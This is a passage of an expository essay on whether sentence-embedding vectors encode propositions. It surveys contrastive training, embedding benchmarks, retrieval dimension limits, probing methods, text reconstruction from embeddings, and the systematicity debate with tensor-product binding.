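Google's BERT, a transformer from 2018, used context much better than the recurrent encoders, but it has a vector for each token and none for the sentence. Averaging its token vectors worked badly. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) reports a mean score of 56.7 for this method on seven sets of rated sentence pairs, compared with 61.3 for averaging plain GloVe vectors. These scores are Spearman correlations times 100, so they measure only how closely the order of the pairs by cosine matches their order by human rating.

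*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) fixed this by training BERT much as Conneau and colleagues had trained InferSent. Two copies of BERT with identical weights each read one sentence, and a pooling step, such as averaging over the tokens, turns each copy's output into one vector. According to *DefSent* (2021), a classifier then predicts the entailment label from the two vectors, **u** and **v**, and their absolute difference, and the training uses two datasets with about a million sentences in total. Sentence-BERT scored 74.9 on the seven sets. InferSent, which was also trained on entailment labels, scored 65.0, so much of the gain probably came from BERT's pretraining.

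SimCSE drops the classifier and trains the cosine directly. Each sentence *i* in a batch of *N* has a partner that should end up close to it, its "positive", and the other sentences' partners serve as "negatives". If **h**ᵢ is the sentence's vector and **h**ᵢ⁺ its partner's, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j^{+})/\tau}}$$

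The temperature τ, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the closest sentences. In the simplest version, each sentence is paired with itself. The encoder processes it twice, and the two vectors differ slightly because of dropout, a standard technique that sets a random tenth of the network's values to zero during training.

Suppose a batch contains just three sentences, and the encoder currently gives "The dog bit the man" these invented similarities:

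| Compared with | Cosine | Cosine ÷ 0.05 | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man (second reading) | 0.95 | 19 | 73.1% |
| The man bit the dog | 0.90 | 18 | 26.9% |
| Interest rates rose | 0.10 | 2 | 0.000003% |

The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31. If training lowers the cosine with "The man bit the dog" from 0.90 to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.05. Lowering the cosine with "Interest rates rose" would barely change the loss. Training with this loss can therefore teach an encoder to distinguish who bit whom, provided that a sentence and its role-reversed version appear in the same batch.

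In practice they almost never do. Gao and colleagues drew a million random sentences from Wikipedia and trained BERT on them in batches of 64. If the other 63 sentences in a batch all had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with "The dog bit the man", the loss would be about 0.001, and the encoder would have little left to learn. An encoder can mostly distinguish a sentence from 63 random ones by its topic.

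A version with labels uses entailed sentences as positives and adds contradictions as further negatives. The simple version scored 76.3 on the seven sets and the version with labels 81.6. Gao and colleagues also varied which pairs they pulled together and tested the results on the development part of one of the seven sets:

| Pairs that training pulls together | Score |
|---|---|
| A sentence and the next one in the text | 67.1 |
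| A sentence and a copy with one word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| A sentence and a sentence that contradicts it | 77.6 |
| Paraphrases made by machine translation | 78.7 |
| A sentence and itself, with different dropout | 82.5 |
| A sentence and a sentence it entails | 84.9 |
| The same, while pushing contradictions away | 86.2 |

An encoder trained to place sentences close to their contradictions scored 77.6, ten points more than one trained on neighbouring sentences, the objective closest to skip-thought's. A sentence and its contradiction usually describe the same scene, and this overlap was enough to produce most of the score. Training the best version to push contradictions apart added only 1.3 points. Training on paraphrases, the obvious material for teaching invariance, worked less well than passing the same sentence through the encoder twice. This may be partly due to the quality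 of the automatic paraphrases and synonyms.

The best version is trained on entailment, which also differs from sameness of proposition. Training moves the vector for "The dog bit the man" towards the vector for "Someone was bitten", although the second sentence conveys less information. "The cat bit the man" also entails "Someone was bitten", so training pulls all three together, and only the negative examples keep them apart. On the Microsoft paraphrase corpus, the version trained with labels scored 73.5%, hardly better than skip-thought six years earlier.

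### Embedding models in 2026

Developers now usually build sentence encoders from large language models. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review screening* (2026) describes two widely used examples. The makers of Qwen3-Embedding trained the Qwen3 language models further on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned them on examples that the Qwen3 models had written. Google built EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million parameters, from its Gemma 3 models. It turns up to 2,048 tokens into one vector of 768 numbers, so a vector of the same size may have to represent a sentence or several pages.

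The usual way to compare such models is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which uses the same datasets and scoring for every model. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard. A model's score depends on which tasks are selected. On the code tasks, for instance, the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model averages 75.4, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026). EmbeddingGemma 2, which puts text, images and sound into one space, scored higher than its predecessor on multilingual text but slightly lower on English.

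The differences between good models can be small. *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) used the same procedure to train transformers and Mamba2 models. Mamba2 is a modern recurrent design that carries a state of fixed size from token to token, as Hinton's translation programs did. The recurrent models scored only 1 to 2 points lower than the transformers on the English tasks.

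MTEB has ten types of task. In bitext mining, a program has to find a sentence's translation among many others, which requires matching content across languages. Pair classification and semantic similarity also concern meaning. Most of the rest, such as classification, clustering, reranking and retrieval, involve sorting texts or finding useful ones. In retrieval, "Who did the dog bite?" should be close to "The dog bit the man", even though a question isn't true or false and so can't express the same proposition as the statement. A model with good retrieval scores has learned which texts are useful to a reader.

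Some recent models also accept instructions about what should count as relevant. A user can ask for programming problems that can be solved by the same method, even if one is about trains and another about chess. The similarity of two texts then depends on the instruction as well as the texts.

### How many sets of documents one dot product can pick out

There is also a mathematical limit on what such similarities can do. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider *n* documents and a search that returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. All vectors have length 1 and *d* dimensions. They ask how large *d* must be if every possible set of *k* documents is to be the result of some query, with each document in the set scoring at least 2γ higher than each document outside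 it. They proved that

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose *k* documents out of *n*. The proof is short. If two queries return different sets, there is a document *a* that only the first returns and a document *b* that only the second returns. The first query must score *a* above *b* by 2γ, and the second must score *b* above *a* by 2γ. Two queries that disagree this much must lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere in *d* dimensions has room for only so many points at that distance from one another.

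For γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the formula gives a minimum of 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The second figure is close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest vectors in research use. Few people want an arbitrary set of 1,000 documents, but Weller and colleagues argue that searches with "and" and "or" can pick out a great many different sets.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, find the limit much less of an obstacle. If any difference in score is enough, however small, 2*k* + 1 dimensions (five for sets of two) suffice for any number of documents. For the largest possible margin, the required dimension grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*), so a collection can become a thousand times larger with only a modest increase in *d*. Weller and colleagues had also trained vectors directly on the correct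 answers and found that the required dimension rose with the number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues traced much of this increase to the training loss, a contrastive loss like SimCSE's. With a different loss, vectors with little more than the minimum five dimensions succeeded almost regardless of the number of documents.

Weller and colleagues' LIMIT dataset provides more telling evidence for the invariance test. Each document lists things that a person likes, such as "Jon likes apples". Each query asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents answer it. With 50,000 documents, leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100. With only 46 documents, the best model got fewer than 60% of them into its top two. Vectors with 12 dimensions can solve the smaller version if a program fits them to the answers, so models with 1,024 to 4,096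 dimensions had more than enough dimensions. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the 46 documents to read.

A document in LIMIT expresses dozens of propositions about one person, and the query concerns one of them. The embedding models evidently produce something like a blend of all the person's likes, in which a single one, such as apples, has little weight. When the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms or near-synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", Qwen3-Embedding's score fell by 39%. Some replacements were broader terms, so the content sometimes changed, but a drop of that size suggests that the vectors still depend on word choice. BM25, a traditional keyword-matching method, had a near-perfect score on the original task, and its score fell by 89%.

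### Same proposition, same topic or same use

A cosine of 0.9 has no fixed meaning. BERT's vectors, before any contrastive training, lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences can have a high similarity. Rank correlation doesn't detect this because it depends only on the order of the similarities. An encoder whose cosines all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can therefore score as well as one whose cosines span the whole range, and no benchmark score establishes a threshold above which two sentences mean the same thing.

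In the SICK dataset, people rated how related pairs of sentences were. They gave "A man is driving a car" and "The car is being driven by a man" the maximum score of 5. They gave "A man is driving a car" and "There is no man driving the car" 3.6, higher than many pairs of sentences that could both be true. That score makes sense as a rating of relatedness, because both sentences are about the same man and the same car. But an encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would put a sentence fairly close to its own contradiction.

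"Same topic" is the best of the three readings for encoders trained on entailment or on random negatives, and "same use" is the best for skip-thought and today's retrieval models. "Same proposition" fits none of these encoders. Paraphrases usually come out close together, so a low similarity is some evidence that two sentences differ in content, but a high similarity is poor evidence that they agree. Someone who searches a company's records for statements equivalent to "The valve was open" should expect "The valve was not open" among the results.

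The vectors may still contain information that the cosine doesn't capture. A cosine reduces two lists of thousands of numbers to one number. InferSent's classifier, given only **u** and **v**, chose the correct label from three entailment labels for 84.5% of new pairs.

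## What can be read back from a vector

InferSent's classifier could distinguish entailment from contradiction because it had learned which numbers in the vectors to rely on. Researchers apply the recovery test by using similar classifiers, called probes, to find out what else a vector contains or, more ambitiously, by reconstructing the whole text from the vector.

### Probing

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder's vectors contain the tense of a sentence. She first freezes the encoder so that its vectors can't change. She labels many sentences "past" or "present", computes their vectors, and trains a probe to predict the label from the vector alone. Finally, she tests the probe on new sentences and compares its accuracy with baselines, such as always guessing the more common label. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add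 up the results, and predict "past" if the total is above a threshold. Many researchers instead use a small neural network, which can also use nonlinear combinations of the numbers.

An early study shows why the baselines matter. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained probes to tell which of two words came first in a sentence. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 91% of the time with vectors from a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input, and 81.1% of the time with skip-thought vectors. It still reached 70% with plain averages of word vectors, which lose the word order.

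The probe had mostly learned which words usually come before others in English. When the researchers removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, its accuracy fell by only about three points. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy fell to chance with the averaged word vectors but stayed almost as high as before with the recurrent network's vectors.

### Ten properties of a sentence

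Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) extended the method to ten properties in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, whose title is a reply to Mooney. For each property they used 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books, with equal numbers for each label. They also blocked some shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no main verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could not pass the test by memorising that "bit" is past.

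The researchers compared three encoder architectures. Two were recurrent networks that process the sentence in both directions. One keeps its final state, and the other keeps the largest value that each number in its state reaches at any word. The third was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in a stack of layers. The researchers trained each architecture on seven tasks, including translation, entailment and predicting the next sentence, and also tested it with random weights. The table gives accuracies for averaged word vectors and for the recurrent network that keeps the largest values, before training and after training on English–German translation.

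| Property | Most common label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Trained to translate | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of its main parts | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
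| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Singular or plural object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Whether an odd word replaces one of the originals | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Whether two clauses are in reverse order | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

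Some scores exceed the human bound because an automatic parser supplied the labels for the grammatical properties, tense and number. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences, and the bound for these properties is the share of the parser's labels that were correct. A probe can exceed this bound by learning to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

Averaged word vectors did very well on the tense of the main verb, although finding that verb seems to require grammar. This is because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence for 95.2% of the test sentences. In "The dog growled, ran across the road and bit the man", for example, all three verbs are in the past tense. Word vectors contain information about tense, and an average preserves what most of the words share, so the probe doesn't have to find the main verb. It should go wrong on a sentence like "The man says that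 the dog growled, ran across the road and bit him", where the main verb is in the present tense and the others are in the past. The same explanation works less well for number, since the subject's number matched the majority in 75.9% of sentences and the object's in 78.7%. The averages scored close to chance on swapped words, replaced words and reversed clauses, where there is no majority to rely on.

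Training the network to translate raised its score for the subject's number from 85.8 to 90.9 but lowered its score for word content from 88.8 to 56.0. A version trained to reproduce its input scored only 17.5 on word content, although its task was to get every word back. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores the words in a complex way that their probe could not easily read. So a probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing.

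None of the ten tasks tests whether a vector contains a proposition. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" express different propositions, but they have the same length, words, grammatical tree, tense and number, and neither has been altered. Identical vectors for the two sentences could therefore yield correct answers on all ten tasks.

### Reconstructing the text

A program that reconstructs the whole sentence recovers who bit whom along with everything else. The earliest attempts, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), recovered only an unordered collection of words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, did much better with a method called Vec2Text, which works by repeated correction:

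1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors writes a first guess from the target vector.
2. The encoder turns this guess into a vector.
3. A second model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from the vectors of the encoder GTR-base. The first guess alone was almost never exactly right. With an OpenAI encoder, the method recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts that averaged 81 tokens. From the vectors of short clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names. These were false names that researchers had inserted to protect the real patients.

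One of the texts was a sentence stating that Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist, was born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The second guess got the town and the day wrong. The third was right except for a missing comma. Both had a cosine of 0.99 with the original. The vector thus contained the correct town and date, but the difference between the true statement and the false one was too small to show in the cosine at two decimal places.

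Morris and colleagues also added a little random noise to the vectors. Search results got only about 2% worse, but the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its previous value. A program trained on noisy vectors might reconstruct the text better, but the result suggests that search relies on large differences between vectors, while recovering the exact wording relies on much smaller ones.

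Newer commercial encoders are also open to this attack. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. Many of the health texts may have been easy to recover because they follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". These texts are also questions or requests, not statements, so Vec2Text can recover text whether or not it expresses a proposition.

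*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model gives different activations at the last token to any two different prompts. The only exceptions are models with particular weights, which random initialisation has zero probability of producing and ordinary training does not lead to. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on several models and found no pair with the same activation.

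The proof guarantees that only one text fits the activations, and the remaining difficulty, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, is finding that text efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues use a program that recovers it one token at a time. An activation depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so once the program has recovered "The dog bit the", it can try possible next tokens until one produces the observed activation. The program recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. However, it needs the activations at every position. The last activation is enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient method for recovering the text from it alone.

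Ten of those 100 prompts were random strings of tokens, which the program recovered as perfectly as the meaningful ones. The theorem also implies that "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" can never have exactly the same activation at the last token, since they are different texts. For a transformer, then, the invariance test can only check whether the two activations are close.

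### Does recovering the text show that a vector encodes the proposition?

It is tempting to argue from these results to a conclusion about propositions:

1. A program can reconstruct "The dog bit the man" from its vector.
2. The vector therefore carries all the information that the sentence carries.
3. The sentence, together with the rules of English, determines the proposition that the dog bit the man.
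4. Whatever carries enough information to determine a proposition encodes that proposition.
5. So the vector encodes the proposition that the dog bit the man.

The first premise is often true of short texts, and the second follows from it. The third needs qualifying because the sentence doesn't specify which dog and which man it is about, though a longer sentence could. The fourth premise is the weakest.

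A zip program compresses the sentence by giving common characters shorter codes and replacing repeated strings with references to their first occurrence. Anyone can recover the sentence perfectly from the resulting file, so the first three premises hold better for the file than for any embedding. But the file isn't organised by meaning. The files for the active and passive versions need not resemble each other, and no part of the file marks the dog as the biter. The file records only characters, and a reader has to unzip it and understand English to learn who bit whom.

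Someone could accept that the zip file encodes the proposition, if "encodes" means only that it passes the recovery test. But in that sense, text files encoded propositions long before anyone trained a sentence encoder, and we learn nothing new from the success of thought vectors. A randomly initialised transformer would also pass, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem applies before any training.

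Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the same difficulty precise for probes. Let *T* be a property such as tense, *S* the sentence and *R* the vectors that a network computes from it. The mutual information *I*(*T*;*S*) measures how much knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the property. Since the network has nothing to work from except the sentence,

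$$I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$$

and the two sides are equal if every sentence gets its own vectors. If past and present are equally common and the sentence always settles which it is, the sentence provides one bit of information about tense. The network's vectors provide the same one bit, and so does the zip file. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing for information in this sense may not be well grounded, and that researchers need to define how *easy* a property is to extract.

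Information is easier to extract from a useful vector than from a zip file. A small probe can learn to read tense from a good sentence embedding with a modest number of examples. It would probably fail on the bytes of a zip file, though a large enough network with enough data might learn to unzip the file and parse the English. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that takes limited data into account. On this measure, processing a sentence can increase the available information, because a network may rearrange what was already there into a form that is easier to learn from. A probing result is therefore evidence about the network only if the probe itself did little of the processing needed to extract the information.

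### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe learning the task itself rather than from information in the vectors. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For comparison, they made up a meaningless task with the same 45 labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it everywhere, so "dog" might always be 17. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the meaningless one.

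A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely affected its accuracy on parts of speech.

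The control can also change which part of a network looks important. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise.

That explanation points to a weakness of the method, because the random labels depend only on the word's identity, which the vectors contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the random task must be due to the probe alone. Its probe, which prompts a language model, learned 74.5% of the random labels and so looked unselective, although other experiments in the paper had suggested that it was selective. Pimentel and colleagues object more fundamentally that, in terms of information, a probe learning a task is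 no different from a vector encoding it, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe.

Researchers have nonetheless kept using control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Control tasks test whether a probe could have produced its score by memorising, which is a narrower question than whether a vector encodes a property.

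### What word associations alone can predict

A selective probe may still detect something other than what its designer intended. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the Llama-2 language models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned the ingredients of a model of the world, not just a large collection of word statistics.

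Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis without a language model. He represented each place by averaging fixed word vectors such as GloVe, which depend only on which words tend to occur near each other. Probes on these averages predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Names of eastern places, for example, tended to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places to words like "ucla" and "purdue", though none of these words specifies a longitude.

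Word vectors have an obvious handicap, since they cannot tell apart places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, one for each place or person. On the items that have such a vector, the results were:

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
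| Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Much of what the probes found in the language models was thus available from word associations, once the name was matched to the right article. The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because predicting the average position of places in the same country scores 0.96 or more. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, probes on every kind of vector predicted that continent's places less accurately than a constant guess.

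The language models still have an advantage. Llama-2's median error was less than a third of the article vectors', and it ordered places within countries better, though still weakly. When the probe had to predict death years from a period missing from its training, Llama-2 and Pythia did slightly better than a constant guess (R² of 0.19 and 0.11), and the fixed vectors did worse. The article vectors also had an easier task, because Barenholtz supplied the right article for each name, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person is meant. He does not conclude that language models lack a model of the world. The largest model he tested was a small one from 2023, and larger models might show a clearer advantage.

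These experiments also don't show that the model represents a proposition, such as that Paris lies at 49 degrees north. The input was a bare name, like "Paris", which is neither true nor false. The researcher chose to look for latitude and trained a probe to predict it from the vector. A reading of 49 degrees shows only that the vector carries information about where Paris is, as a postmark carries information about where someone mailed a letter.

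### Decodable and used

Static vectors also cannot explain away evidence from experiments that change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. Barenholtz does not dispute these experiments. His examples include interventions on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello and the steering of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such experiments test whether a network uses the information in its activations. No probe can settle this, because a network may not use what a probe can decode, and Barenholtz cites *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) among the work supporting this point.

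For example, Adi and colleagues found that a probe could predict a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against 20% for always guessing the most common length. This seems to work mainly because averages of many word vectors have a smaller magnitude than averages of a few, as positive and negative values cancel out. Although a probe can read this information, it has no effect on a search that ranks sentences by cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude.

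To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers can remove the direction the probe relies on and check whether the network still does its task. If performance drops, something in that direction mattered, though perhaps not the property the probe was trained on. If performance does not drop, the result is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. The network may hold the same information in other directions, where a newly trained probe could still find it. Swapping one content for another, as in the bandage example, is more informative because researchers can predict how the model's answer should change.

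### Predicting activations from properties

A probe that predicts a property from a vector doesn't show how much of the vector is devoted to that property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead use an "encoding probe", which predicts the activations from a list of properties of the input. They then leave out one group of properties at a time and measure how much worse the prediction gets. For example, if words and grammar together leave 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and words alone leave 45%, then grammar explains 5 percentage points that words don't.

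Many words are almost always nouns or almost always verbs, so an ordinary probe may predict the part of speech just by identifying the word. Shen and colleagues' method addresses this problem. When they applied it to BERT, leaving out grammar made the prediction worse even with the words still in, though not by as much as leaving out the words did. BERT's activations therefore reflect grammar beyond what fixed word vectors can explain.

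The two kinds of probe can give very different results, because information can be decodable from activations yet account for very little of them. In one study, researchers further trained a speech model to recognise who was speaking. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers with better than baseline accuracy. But leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe barely changed how well it predicted those layers' activations, while leaving out the speaker's identity made the activations almost impossible to predict.

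The encoding probe measures only statistical association, so it does not test whether the network uses a property either. Its results also depend on which properties the researchers list and how richly they describe them. A property can account for little of the variation and still be important. A network might mark the difference between "The dog bit the man" and "The dog did not bite the man" with a small shift in one direction. That shift would add very little to the total variation, even if everything the model wrote next depended on it.

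## Whether vectors record who did what to whom

To pass the structure test, a vector must record who bit whom in a way that carries over to other sentences. Critics argued in the 1980s that neural networks could not explain this kind of regularity. One reply gave a precise account of how a vector might bind words to roles.

### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), pointed out that no native speaker can say in English that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. People who learned English from a phrase book would be different. They could memorise the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of language *systematicity*. They thought that thought has it too, and used it to argue against connectionism,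 the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. To think something is to be in a state that represents it.
3. The best explanation of why the two abilities go together is that the two representations have the same parts in different arrangements.
4. The representations in a connectionist network do not have such parts.
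5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where its states represent things.

The premise about abilities is hard to dispute in the case of humans, and Fodor and Pylyshyn extend it to other animals. If it were false of other animals, one of them could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never be able to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that this is an empirical question, and say they are prepared to bet that animal minds don't usually have such gaps. Connectionists already agreed that their networks contained representations.

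The step from abilities to parts is less secure, because it depends on there being no better explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that someone could build a network with only one of the abilities as easily as one with both, since nothing about networks in general links the two. A defender of networks might reply that training links them. A network that has learned from millions of sentences, with the same nouns as subjects and as objects, may never end up with one ability but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably not accept this explanation, because they insist that systematicity is no accident, and the explanation depends on which sentences the network happened to see.

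When Fodor and Pylyshyn said that networks lack parts, they had in mind proposals like one Hinton made in 1987, in which a single feature stood for both an identity and a role. The thought that John loves the girl would then be a list of features such as "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". If these features are atomic, "John-agent" is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". A network could then have "John-agent" without "John-patient", and it would be unexplained why people never have one without the other.

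The argument is about the form of representations, not what propositions are. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that both sides can agree that the thought that P is part of the thought that P and Q, yet disagree about whether the mental representation has parts. Someone who takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds can therefore do without structured content, but still has to explain why the two abilities go together.

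*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991) argues that connectionism isn't an adequate theory of thinking if it can't explain systematicity. On its account, if connectionism does explain systematicity, but with processes that are sensitive to the parts of representations, it only describes how a brain might implement a "language of thought", a system of sentence-like symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as implementations, but thought psychologists would learn about as much from them as from biophysics.

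If networks merely implement a symbol system, Hinton was wrong that thoughts are nothing like symbolic expressions, but a vector could still encode a proposition. If networks have no structured representations, the vectors fail the structure test. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that nobody had seriously proposed a way to build parts into a network's representations.

### Binding by multiplication

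Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a way for vectors to record who did what to whom. One vector stands for a *filler*, such as the dog, and another for a *role*, such as agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on). A network binds the two by multiplying every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector. The result is their tensor product, written with the symbol ⊗. The vector for a whole structure is the sum of the tensor products for its filler-role pairs.

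Let dog be (1, 0) and man (0, 1), and let agent be (1, 0) and patient (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which would have a role of its own, "The dog bit the man" becomes

$$\text{dog}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{man}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "The man bit the dog" becomes

$$\text{man}\otimes\text{agent}+\text{dog}\otimes\text{patient}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

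If the network just added the word vectors, both sentences would give (1, 1). Their matrices are different, and a network can recover who did what by *unbinding*. Multiplying the matrix for "The dog bit the man" by the agent vector gives (1, 0), the dog, and doing the same with the matrix for "The man bit the dog" gives (0, 1), the man. "The man was bitten by the dog" gets the same matrix as "The dog bit the man", provided something has already worked out the roles from the grammar.

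In this simple example, the four numbers in each matrix could also be read as dog-agent, dog-patient, man-agent and man-patient, the atomic features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. They differ from atomic features because the network builds all four from the same two fillers and two roles. A network that has a vector for "postman" can therefore already represent the postman as biter and as bitten. Unbinding also returns the same dog vector from either role.

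The roles need not have separate columns either. Let patient be (1, 1) instead, so that it overlaps with agent. "The dog bit the man" is now

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

To find the agent, the network multiplies by (1, −1), because this vector has a dot product of 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector. The result is (1, 0), the original vector for the dog. An unbinding vector like (1, −1) exists for each role whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

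Multiplying fillers by roles produces long vectors. Fillers of 1,000 numbers and roles of 10 give a vector of 10,000 numbers. Putting one clause inside another, as in "The vet thinks that the dog bit the man", requires multiplying by a role again, which gives 100,000 numbers, and each further level makes the vector ten times longer. Smolensky showed that a network can extract the parts with complete accuracy as long as the structure doesn't exceed the network's capacity. A network of fixed size can also hold larger structures, but the parts interfere with one another more as the structure grows.

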